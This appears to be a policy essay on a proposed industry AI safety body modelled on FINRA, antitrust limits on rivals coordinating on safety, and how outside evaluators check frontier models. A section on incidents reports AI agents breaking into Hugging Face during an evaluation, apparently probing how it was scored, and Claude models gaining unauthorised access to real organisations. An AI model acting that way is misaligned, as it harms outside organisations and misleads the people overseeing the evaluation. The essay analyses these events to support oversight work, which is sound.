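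The companies had not agreed on whether SAFA should test models itself. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already does some testing. 李 reports that some members of the working group doubted that CAISI had the resources to keep up with more complex models and wanted to supplement its tests. They had not settled how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work.

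Nuclear weapons are a good reason to keep a government tester involved. SAFA's staff could write tests of hacking capabilities without the government's help, but they would have to rely on it for tests of nuclear weapons capabilities because so much of the relevant information is classified.

Membership was also undecided. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, but its planners did not expect Meta or many developers of open-weight models to join in the first round. Those developers could come under its standards later if their models crossed the threshold. Starting without them may make SAFA easier to launch, but it leaves out some of the models for which review before release matters most, because developers cannot recall weights once they are published.

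Some people in the industry worry that SAFA could become a barrier to competitors, particularly open-weight developers with little say over its standards. According to 李, someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new organisation, which may not solve the problem. The Forum already publishes guidance, so SAFA would add little unless it could also find out what companies are doing and make them change it.

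### How FINRA got its power

FINRA can do both because Congress gave it legal authority. In 1938 the Maloney Act added section 15A to the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The new section let associations of securities dealers register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates US securities markets, and police their own members. Congress wanted to regulate thousands of dealers without greatly expanding the SEC.

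Joining was voluntary at first, but members of the resulting association, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), could refuse non-members the discounts that dealers gave one another. This made membership worthwhile for firms that traded often. The SEC later supervised the remaining non-members itself, until Congress required almost every broker that deals with the public to join a registered association in 1983. NASD became FINRA in 2007, when it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

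To change a rule, FINRA's staff draft a proposal, its board approves it, and FINRA files it with the SEC. The SEC publishes most proposals for public comment and approves them if they are consistent with the Securities Exchange Act. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules itself.

FINRA examines its member firms regularly and visits riskier ones more often. Its Rule 8210 lets investigators demand documents and testimony, and anyone who refuses can be barred from the industry. If investigators find a serious violation, they can bring a case before a hearing panel, which can fine, suspend or expel the firm. An expelled firm can no longer do business with the public.

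Companies can't escape these penalties by resigning from FINRA, and the SEC can step in if FINRA protects its members, as industry bodies sometimes do. In 1996 the SEC censured NASD, FINRA's predecessor, for failing to police dealers on the Nasdaq stock market, and found that those dealers had too much influence over the association. The SEC then obtained reforms, including more independent governance and more money for enforcement. If SAFA failed in the same way, no public agency would have the same legal power to reform it.

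### Which features SAFA would share

Like FINRA, SAFA would be an industry body that writes standards, but the two have few other similarities. The table compares them and includes Hassabis's proposal because it is closer to FINRA than SAFA is.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokers that deal with the public | Voluntary review at first, then required for the US market | Undecided |
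| Public supervisor | SEC | Federal oversight | None |
| Rules | FINRA drafts them and the SEC approves most changes | Tests written with developers at first, later independently | Standards written by SAFA; procedure unclear |
| Inspection | Examines firms and can demand records | Tests models with federal agencies | Supports outside tests; may run its own |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | No US release for a model that fails, once review is compulsory | Not set out |
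| Funding | Mostly its members | Mostly industry | Unclear |
| Appeals | Internal appeal, then the SEC and a federal court | Not addressed | Unclear |

Suppose a SAFA member quietly loosens its biology filter because customers complain about refusals. A certified auditor might notice, or an employee might report it, and SAFA could then tell the company it had broken the standard. FINRA could go further in a comparable case by demanding internal records, holding a hearing and stopping the firm from trading. Unless a contract or law gave it similar powers, SAFA would depend on the company's cooperation or on bad publicity.

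SAFA could obtain some of these powers by contract. Members could agree in advance to hand over records, accept a panel's decision and pay fines. Such a contract would bind only the companies that signed it, which would probably be the ones most willing to accept checks. It would still help by making it harder for a careful company to abandon its promises when competition intensified.

FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can expel one without much effect on the others. If SAFA started with three members, losing one would shrink its membership by a third and perhaps end its supervision of one of the world's most dangerous models. SAFA would have a strong reason to forgive a violation, and its members would know this.

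### Who votes and who pays

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written in July by Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, considers a body based on FINRA a reasonable choice but warns that poor design could ruin it. The paper's first concern is the body's independence. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers paid credit rating agencies to rate their bonds, which gave the agencies a reason to rate them generously. AI companies that pay for their own evaluations could create the same conflict.

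To protect its independence, FINRA has more public governors than industry representatives on its board. Small, mid-sized and large firms elect separate industry governors, so the largest firms don't choose them all. According to the Council paper, this still doesn't guarantee independence, because public members' conflicts of interest can change over time and shift the board away from public priorities.

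SAFA's voting rules are unknown, but even simple ones could give the founders a lot of control. Suppose each member has one vote and a new rule needs a two-thirds majority. With six members, the three founders could block any rule and would need only one other company to pass one. With 12, they would need two allies to block a rule and five to pass one. If they could also decide who joins, they could keep the membership small.

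The companies also gain influence by setting the threshold for what counts as a frontier model. If they set it too low, smaller developers would have to pay for reviews of models that pose little danger. If they set it too high, a rival's dangerous model might not be reviewed. An independent panel could choose the threshold, but its members would need expertise found mostly inside the companies.

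The reported candidates for SAFA's leadership show how small the pool is. 李 names Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who headed the White House science office under President Biden, as possible leaders. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who sat on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advised CAISI. Christiano would bring unusual knowledge of both OpenAI and CAISI, but he would have a conflict of interest if SAFA judged an OpenAI model. He might have to give up one role or stay out of those decisions. Some of the candidates had not yet been approached.

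The Council proposal would split the body's work into three parts with different funding. AI companies would not fund the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". They would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through an engineering organisation such as MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks. A separate group would carry out the evaluations.

This division makes financial sense, because writing a standard mainly takes people's time, while testing a frontier model also takes expensive computing power. It would also keep companies out of the decision where their influence could do the most harm. But someone else would have to fund the standards. A government could, although that would bring political influence, and a foundation that held shares in an AI company would have a conflict of interest similar to the company's.

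Funding is also harder to protect in a voluntary body. If three companies each paid a third of SAFA's budget and one left after a critical report, the other two would have to pay 50% more to keep the budget the same. Any founder could therefore discourage criticism by threatening to leave. That threat would be weaker if members paid several years in advance. FINRA is much less vulnerable to a single member leaving, because few firms can leave and stay in business.

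### Testing secrets and changing models

The Council's other concerns are mostly about testing. An evaluator with early access to every company's models would learn which ones could break into which kinds of system, so it would be an attractive target for foreign spies. FINRA's examiners handle confidential business records, which are rarely national security assets. SAFA might therefore need government help with its security even if it wanted to avoid government control.

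SAFA would also need guaranteed access to models. The Council notes that companies currently decide for each release whether to give evaluators access, and do so under confidentiality agreements. An evaluator that criticises one model may worry about losing access to the next. A membership contract could give SAFA the right to test every model above its threshold, but companies would have to agree to this before they knew what SAFA might find.

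After a model passes, its developer can still loosen a filter, give an agent new tools or admit more customers to a less restricted version, all without training a new model. A certificate based only on a test before release would then no longer describe the product in use. SAFA could require a new review after certain changes, but if every minor update required one, reviewers would have little time for dangerous changes.

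Foreign governments may not trust an American body funded by American companies either. The Council's paper predicts reluctance in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo. Two days before The Information described SAFA, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI, according to Stan. An industry body could offer foreign governments seats on its board or publish its methods so their own institutes could repeat its tests.

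### Appeals and departures

A FINRA member that loses before a hearing panel can appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council, a committee within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. In November 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because it was concerned that expulsion could destroy the firm first. An AI standards body with the power to keep products off the market would probably need similar government review.

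SAFA would need an appeals process that different parties could use. A developer might dispute a failed test, an auditor might dispute a refusal to certify it, and a small company might argue that its model is below the frontier threshold. If all the judges came from larger competitors, the small company would have good reason to doubt the result.

An appeal also takes time, and an AI company may be only a few months ahead of its competitors. A dangerous capability could spread if the model stayed on sale during a long appeal, but keeping it off the market could make its developer lose that lead over a mistaken test result. The body could set a deadline of a few weeks for the appeal and let the developer sell the model in the meantime with the disputed capability restricted. Such a restriction would not work for a model with open weights, because users could remove it.

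A company that leaves FINRA normally has to stop dealing with the public, and FINRA can still bring a case over past conduct for two years. A company that left SAFA could keep selling its models unless customers, insurers or governments required membership. SAFA could discourage companies from leaving by sharing jailbreak warnings or testing tools only with members, much as NASD once kept dealer discounts for its members. But the public would also suffer if a former member's filter failed because the company hadn't been warned, so it would be safer to share urgent warnings with everyone and keep less important benefits for members. Competition law would also limit how far rivals could disadvantage an outsider.

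### How much government

Graham Steele (2026) considers SAFA's lack of a public supervisor a fundamental weakness. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, published by the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, he argues that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. NASD's record supports him, since the association had legal powers and experienced staff but still needed the SEC to correct it.

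Stavros Gadinis is more worried about political control, and in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026) argues for independent standards and audits instead of a regulator controlled by the White House. A president who could approve or block each model might favour friendly companies or punish critical ones. The risk is especially serious because a government that tests a model's hacking ability may also want to use it.

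A law could reconcile these positions by giving a public agency power to approve a standards body's rules and hear appeals, without letting the White House decide on individual releases. Courts could review the agency's decisions. This would keep the most useful part of FINRA's design while limiting political interference, but Congress would have to act.

President Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, but on 4 October he created a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton, a former SEC chair, has pointed to the way financial regulators developed risk models with the industry. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the task force is considering compulsory incident reports and has 120 days to make recommendations, so its deadline is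 1 February 2027. If the government requires reports, SAFA might supply the technical definitions, or its own reporting rules might become redundant.

Even the companies planning SAFA don't seem to think a private body is enough. ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked the US government to establish formal safety standards and a regulatory body. In November, Amodei published an outline of a federal law that included testing and auditing. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that under his plan, government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test models, and a regulator could block the release of any that were too dangerous. SAFA could help run such a system by certifying auditors or writing tests, but the power to stop a release would come from the law.

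## What competition law allows rivals to agree

A company is legally free to refuse to sell almost anything it makes, but competitors that agree not to sell a product may break section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion. Suppose three AI developers each have a model that writes working exploits, and they agree to offer it only to large security firms. Small firms that can no longer buy it would find it harder to compete with the large ones. The developers may also raise the price, because none of them has to fear that another will sell the tool more widely. A court could see this as a cartel limiting output or a plan to exclude competitors, even if the developers only wanted to keep the tool from criminals.

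The same developers don't break the law if each decides alone to restrict the tool, even if each has seen what the others are doing, because Section 1 applies only to agreements. But a court can infer an unwritten agreement from meetings, messages and behaviour that would make little sense for a company acting alone.

### Per se illegality and the rule of reason

US courts treat some agreements as illegal per se, meaning illegal in themselves, because they almost always harm competition. Examples are agreements to fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers, and bare agreements between competitors to limit output. The plaintiff has to prove only that the agreement existed, and the companies can't defend it by showing that they meant well.

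Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing whether the agreement harms competition on balance. The plaintiff must first show substantial harm, such as higher prices or fewer products. The companies can respond that the agreement also helps competition, for instance by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a milder restriction would have achieved the same benefit. These cases are slow and expensive, and defendants usually win them, so the choice of test often decides the outcome. A private plaintiff who wins under either test can collect three times the loss.

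Good intentions don't by themselves make an agreement between rivals lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society's ethics code barred engineers from discussing price with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to weigh that argument. It held that the rule of reason concerns an agreement's effect on competition, and that companies can't justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Companies that think their industry is too dangerous for competition have to take that argument to Congress.

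AI developers that agreed to delay their models because racing is dangerous would make nearly the same argument as the engineers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of unnamed antitrust experts, quotes one who thinks the 1978 decision arguably stops courts from weighing safety against lost competition.

The decision still leaves room for safety measures that help buyers. A shared test of whether an AI agent stays within its instructions helps competition by letting customers compare products. This argument is harder to make for a filter on weapons questions, since the filter mostly protects people who aren't customers. But an agreement to use such a filter is unlikely to be challenged in court, because there is no lawful market in help with building a biological weapon. Agreements on dual-use capabilities raise the greatest legal difficulty. Honest security testers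 want to buy exploit tools, so an agreement to withhold them restricts legitimate trade.

### Five kinds of cooperation

The ranking below is an estimate based on cases from other industries.

| Cooperation | Legal risk | Likely test | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | Low | Rule of reason | Talks may stray into prices or product plans |
| Common tests | Low to moderate | Rule of reason | Powerful members may write tests that rivals fail |
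| Common vetting criteria | Moderate | Rule of reason | Criteria may shut out small firms or competitors |
| Refusing a named customer | High | Either | Joint refusal to deal, or boycott |
| Agreeing release dates | Highest | Possibly per se | Direct limit on output and innovation |

According to a legal analysis on Mondaq of the exemption debate, discussions of model capabilities, release timing and training investment carry more legal risk than discussions of model vulnerabilities, malicious uses, incidents and defensive techniques. This matters for the Frontier Model Forum because its information-sharing agreement also covers dangerous capabilities. A warning that an unreleased model can hack into power stations may be useful to a rival's safety staff, but it also reveals what product is coming. Companies could reduce the risk by sending such warnings to a government agency or an independent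 body, which would pass on only what other developers need for defence.

Common tests are usually lawful, but a company can abuse the process that produces them. *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a model electrical code that many states and cities adopt as law. The private association that writes the code was considering approving plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, and other steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

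The jury found that Allied had broken none of the association's rules and had acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic was unsafe, but it still held Allied liable for subverting the process. On appeal, Allied claimed the immunity that companies have when they lobby the government. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the association was a private body whose members had commercial interests in the result.

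SAFA's founders would face the same danger if they could outvote everyone else on a test that their competitors' models fail. The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 offers some protection to standards bodies that balance their participants' interests and provide due process and appeals. Courts must judge these bodies under the rule of reason, and if a body has notified the government, a winning plaintiff can recover only its actual losses. The Act does not protect the companies that take part in them.

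The legal risk of common vetting criteria depends largely on whether each company can still make exceptions. If OpenAI and Anthropic both accept the same professional certificate as evidence of skill, a tester without one can still try to persuade either company. If they agree to reject every tester who lacks the certificate, they have jointly closed the market to those testers.

A shared blacklist of customers is riskier still. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to a Texas securities dealer, without telling him why or giving him a hearing. The Supreme Court found that this broke antitrust law, although Congress had given the exchange a duty to police its members. AI companies would be safer if they shared evidence of a customer's misuse, gave the customer a chance to reply, and each decided independently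 whether to cut the customer off.

### The lawsuit over an alleged slowdown

Agreements on release dates are already in dispute. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (now called SpaceXAI). CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow AI development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". Their argument resembles the Supreme Court's reasoning in the engineers' case.

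The evidence described in press accounts is mostly public. Amodei published his call for a slower pace on 12 September, and the heads of the other three developers responded favourably the same day. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs trace the alleged coordination back to a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, so Anthropic's later decision to delay its next model would be lawful on their theory unless they could show that it was part of a deal.

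The suit has two weaknesses. First, praising a rival's essay is not the same as agreeing to delay a product, and the press accounts mention no agreed date or limit. Second, the subscribers must show that they were harmed. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a recent case in which consumers claimed that Google's default search deals had held back innovation. Judge Rita Lin dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have been available. The subscribers would have similar trouble proving that they would otherwise have had a better chatbot.

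Another case in the same update could matter more for a shared standards body. In July, a federal appeals court revived claims that Atlantic City casino hotels had sent non-public data to the same software supplier and colluded on room prices through it. In 2025, a different appeals court had rejected a similar case about Las Vegas hotels. If AI companies sent SAFA their unreleased models' test results and planned launch dates, and then all followed its advice on timing, a plaintiff could argue that SAFA played the same role as the software.

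### The debate over an exemption

Amodei had foreseen the problem and wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Andrew Ferguson reacted three days later. He chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce competition law. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports his personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together. He thought they wanted barriers to protect them from challengers.

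Stanley Woodward, the third-ranking official at the Justice Department and the head of its antitrust work, was more welcoming. *US Weighs Antitrust Guidance on AI Safety, Top DOJ Official Says* (Nylen, 2026) reports that on 17 September he promised to meet any frontier laboratory with a concern, and said that none had asked. By 7 October, however, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which went well beyond a waiver for conversations, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

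Two former Biden administration officials were also skeptical of an antitrust exemption, Mondaq reports. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argued that existing laws already deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought that AI firms don't need to coordinate to make their products safe. He added that genuine collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

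OpenAI largely agreed with Kanter on that last point. Its lobbyist Chris Lehane did not think OpenAI, Anthropic and Google needed a waiver to talk about safety. Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin its safety work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. In the Chamber of Commerce survey, most of the experts opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

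These critics are right about threat information and probably about common tests. Kanter's argument is weaker when a company wants to keep a capability away from the public, because a less careful rival can undo the restriction. An exemption wouldn't stop that rival either, because it would only permit an agreement, which the rival could refuse to join. A law that set the same release conditions for everyone would solve both problems. Companies can legally lobby for such a law together, because the immunity that Allied Tube failed to get covers joint appeals to lawmakers.

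### What the agencies can offer

The usual model for new guidance is a policy statement that the Justice Department and the FTC issued in April 2014. It assured companies that sharing technical information about cyberattacks, such as the signatures of malicious software, was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if they designed the exchange properly. This information differs from what cartels use, such as prices, output and business plans. Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which created a temporary antitrust exemption for sharing cyber threat information. Information about a jailbreak that makes a model write malware resembles what the statement and the act cover, but information about one that makes it explain how to grow a pathogen fits less well because that jailbreak threatens no computer network.

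A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter about its own plan. The company describes the plan in writing, and the department says whether it currently expects to sue. SAFA's founders could submit their draft rules before the body starts work. But the department can change its mind, and its letter doesn't bind state governments or private plaintiffs, so a letter could not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit. Courts may still find agency guidance persuasive, according to Mondaq.

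Woodward said in September that the administration was considering an update of the cyber guidance to cover AI. By early December there were no reports that it had issued one. On 5 November the Justice Department announced an AI task force, which is to write guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct involving AI. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* mentions no plans for antitrust guidance on safety cooperation.

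### The European position

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but exempts some that bring wider benefits. Huijts writes in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that coordinating the pace of AI development could break Article 101 if it restricted innovation or put new entrants at a disadvantage. Carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be allowed if they don't stop competitors from entering the market or growing.

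Constantin (2026) claims in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Europe "has nobody to ask" for a waiver. This is mostly true. Since 2004, companies in the EU have had to judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies for an exception, though the European Commission can give informal guidance on new questions.

Technical agreements between rivals can also make products worse. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. A common AI safety standard should therefore set a minimum and leave every company free to exceed it.

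### Do safety standards protect incumbents?

Ferguson's suspicion rests on the economic claim that safety rules cost established companies little and keep others out. The newsletter AI Central applies this claim to the White House accord. It argues, without giving figures, that the signatories already have the safety teams and board committees the accord describes, while smaller and open-weight developers would have to pay to build them if the accord became law.

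The claim depends on which costs are fixed. A company has to write a safety framework, secure its weights, test its model for weapons uplift and pay an auditor whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Other costs, such as running classifiers, reviewing flagged conversations and vetting applicants, grow with use. If the fixed costs came to $10 million a year, they would take 0.05% of revenue at a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% at one that earns $50 million.

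Falling development costs make this more important. In August Ferguson said that building a competitive model seemed to be getting cheaper, which he took as a good sign for competition, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). But as development gets cheaper, fixed safety costs make up a larger share of the total, as screening costs do when DNA gets cheaper.

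AI Central overstates how ready the incumbents are. Meta and xAI signed the accord, but their 2025 frameworks scored poorly on governance, so a strict version would cost them money too. The leading companies also compete hard with one another. In March, a White House official counted at least five frontier laboratories and saw no concentration problem, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). Safety rules are therefore more likely to hurt new entrants than to end competition among the current leaders. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, has objected to a small group of companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere's own safety framework received a low grade, so the company has an interest in lighter rules.

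A standard that requires a classifier would burden open-weight developers most, because they can't run one on downloaded copies of their models. It would bar them from the market even if they had found another way to make the model safe. A standard that specifies the result instead, for example that the model must not help a novice past certain steps in making a weapon, would let them comply by removing the knowledge from the model. Some open-weight models would still fail this standard because they were dangerous.

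A standards body could lower the fixed costs of testing by offering shared tools, charging fees in proportion to revenue and starting with a cheap screening test, so that only developers of models with worrying results pay for the full examination. Exempting small companies would be simpler, but a small company's model can give as much uplift as a large one's, so subsidising their tests would be safer.

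## Outside checks on whether companies comply

A common standard can be lawful and still restrain nobody if outsiders can't tell which companies meet it. An outside evaluator may assess how capable a model is, whether its safeguards work, or whether the company followed its own rules. These questions need separate answers because a company can measure its model's hacking ability honestly and then install an unreliable filter, or build an excellent filter and skip a review that its safety framework requires.

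### What an evaluator needs to see

| Question | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|
| How capable is the model? | A version that has not learned to refuse, with the filters off, and enough time to test it |
| Do the safeguards work? | The version customers will use, the filters' responses and settings, and a list of known weaknesses |
| Did the company follow its own rules? | Internal test reports, records of decisions, access logs, and staff who can speak freely |

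*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels, each combining access to the model, information about it and time to evaluate it.

At the lowest level, AL1, evaluators have "black-box" access, which means they can send the model requests and read its answers and written reasoning. The company also supplies a version without refusal training, lets evaluators switch off the classifiers, and makes basic statements about its own test results. AL2 adds "grey-box" access, which lets evaluators fine-tune the model, see how likely it was to choose each word, and see how the classifiers respond. AL3 gives evaluators "white-box" access, so they can examine and change the calculations inside the model. They also get the company's full test reports, its filter thresholds, and its rules on which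 employees can use the model.

The difference matters for rare behaviours. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator with AL1 access who asks 1,000 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. With AL2 access, an evaluator who knows which answer to look for can calculate its probability from the probabilities of its words, without waiting for it to appear.

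Evaluators with AL1 access can therefore roughly estimate a model's capabilities, but they usually need AL2 or AL3 to judge its safeguards reliably. Even AL3 only partly shows whether a company follows its own rules, because Charnock and colleagues designed the levels for testing dangerous capabilities. An evaluator could inspect every part of a model without learning who approved its release or whether the company really postponed its training.

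Evaluators have often had less than AL1. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with EU law, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. In public documents, the researchers found no case of a company giving evaluators more than 20 business days, or white-box access to a closed model, though some companies may have given more access than they disclosed. The researchers consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier developers.

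Companies have a real security reason to hesitate before giving outside evaluators access to their models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-funded report for RUSI, lists dangers including model theft, stolen credentials and access that continues after the work ends. Criminals would most want to steal the version of a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests. Companies can reduce these risks by using accounts that expire, or by letting evaluators study a model's internals while the weights stay on the company's servers.

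Security is a much weaker reason for companies to withhold records of their decisions. A safety committee's minutes may contain commercial secrets, but they rarely help anyone carry out an attack. Companies could therefore let outsiders check whether they follow their own rules at relatively little risk to the public, but this is what outsiders check least.

### Who checks now

Most independent evaluators specialise. METR, a non-profit, measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Another evaluator, Irregular, tests models' hacking ability, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute works on auditing. According to Hurel and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum sees outside evaluations as an addition to a company's own tests. Evaluators can confirm the company's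 results, try their own methods or supply skills the company lacks.

The UK's AI Security Institute is the most established government evaluator. It assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and it is publicly funded, so it doesn't depend on fees from developers. It has also examined safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institute and its American counterpart several versions of their classifiers and details of known weaknesses. But companies take part voluntarily, and the institute cannot stop a release.

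The American counterpart, CAISI, is smaller. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) calls it a "bit player" in the current debates. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an executive order required federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*).

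### Testing for the US government

President Trump set up a federal testing scheme in June 2026 through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order requires agencies to develop classified benchmarks for hacking ability and to decide what level makes a model a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners. The order rules out using the scheme to create compulsory licensing or preclearance, according to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

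Thirty days include about 21 business days, so a developer that allowed the full period would roughly meet the European minimum. Testing would also come early enough to influence who gets vetted access. But the order covers only hacking, so it does not provide for equivalent tests of whether a model can help with biological or chemical weapons.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the administration had finalised the framework by early August, weeks after AI agents had broken into outside companies. Officials were discussing it with Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to CADE Project's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models*, but the White House had not confirmed whether any of them had agreed to submit a model. In September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models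 remains hidden* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished.

Keeping test questions secret, as Hassabis proposes, makes sense, but keeping the whole framework secret is harder to justify. Customers and rival developers can't tell which companies take part or what happens when a model does worryingly well on the tests. A company could also advertise that the government had tested its model without saying what the government found.

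The scheme gives the government no power to delay or block a release, but the government has other means of pressure, such as export controls, which had already made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time. A developer may cooperate with a voluntary test because it fears what officials might do if it refuses. This pressure could make the scheme effective, but it would also leave companies unsure what the rules are.

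### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

Outside investigators faced a harder task after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its technical report, OpenAI did not find until 20 July, four days later, that its own agents had probably carried it out.

In its *Brief independent investigation*, published on 26 August, METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part in the incident. METR was more cautious about the agents' reasons, concluding that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. Investigators can study what a model wrote while it was working, but a model doesn't necessarily write down everything that influences it.

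An investigation of one attack also can't establish how many smaller incidents went unnoticed, or whether the controls a company adds afterwards will work. Investigators depend on the company for most of the records and usually start work after the damage is done.

An auditor could easily miss such an event. CADE Project reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs and found three in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. An auditor who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding any of the three. Auditors therefore need tools that search all of a company's records, and some way to confirm that the records are complete.

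In October, NIST and two American security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents of this kind. According to ExecutiveGov, they include notifying the government and confirming that AI agents are contained before they resume work. A company that followed the practices would leave investigators better records.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators, who would have "employee-like access" according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. An evaluator who attends meetings and reads internal messages might notice within days that a company had loosened a filter or skipped a review, which a short test before release cannot show.

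Sanger writes that all the signatories of the White House accord committed to embedding outside experts. The accord's text is weaker, because it requires an external auditor or evaluator but not one embedded in the company. Sanger compares embedded experts with the inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency sends to nuclear sites. However, the agency chooses its own inspectors, while a company making a voluntary promise can choose its evaluators unless it agrees otherwise.

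Evaluators who share an office with the people they check may come to think like them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates American nuclear plants, stations its own inspectors at each plant and limits how long they can stay at one site. AI companies could rotate evaluators in the same way, though each newcomer would need time to learn how the company works. Employee-like access can let evaluators see almost everything, but it is of little use unless they are also free to report problems outside the company, which employees may not be.

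### How nuclear operators check one another

American nuclear operators have inspected one another's plants for more than four decades. They started after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, when a valve stuck open, operators misread the situation and part of the reactor core melted. A similar valve failure had occurred at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but the lesson had not reached the operators at Three Mile Island. A presidential commission led by John Kemeny told the industry to set its own standards of excellence and independently check that plants met them.

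The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December, and every utility with a nuclear plant joined. Roughly every two years, an INPO team visits each plant for about two weeks. The team includes experienced staff from other utilities, who watch people work, interview them and look for bad habits as well as broken rules. INPO then gives the plant a confidential rating from 1 (best) to 5.

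The political scientist Joseph Rees studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the utilities' belief that one more serious accident could shut down the whole industry. Rees describes a yearly meeting at which INPO showed the chief executives one another's ratings. An executive who might have ignored a long technical report had to sit with his peers as they learned that his plant was near the bottom.

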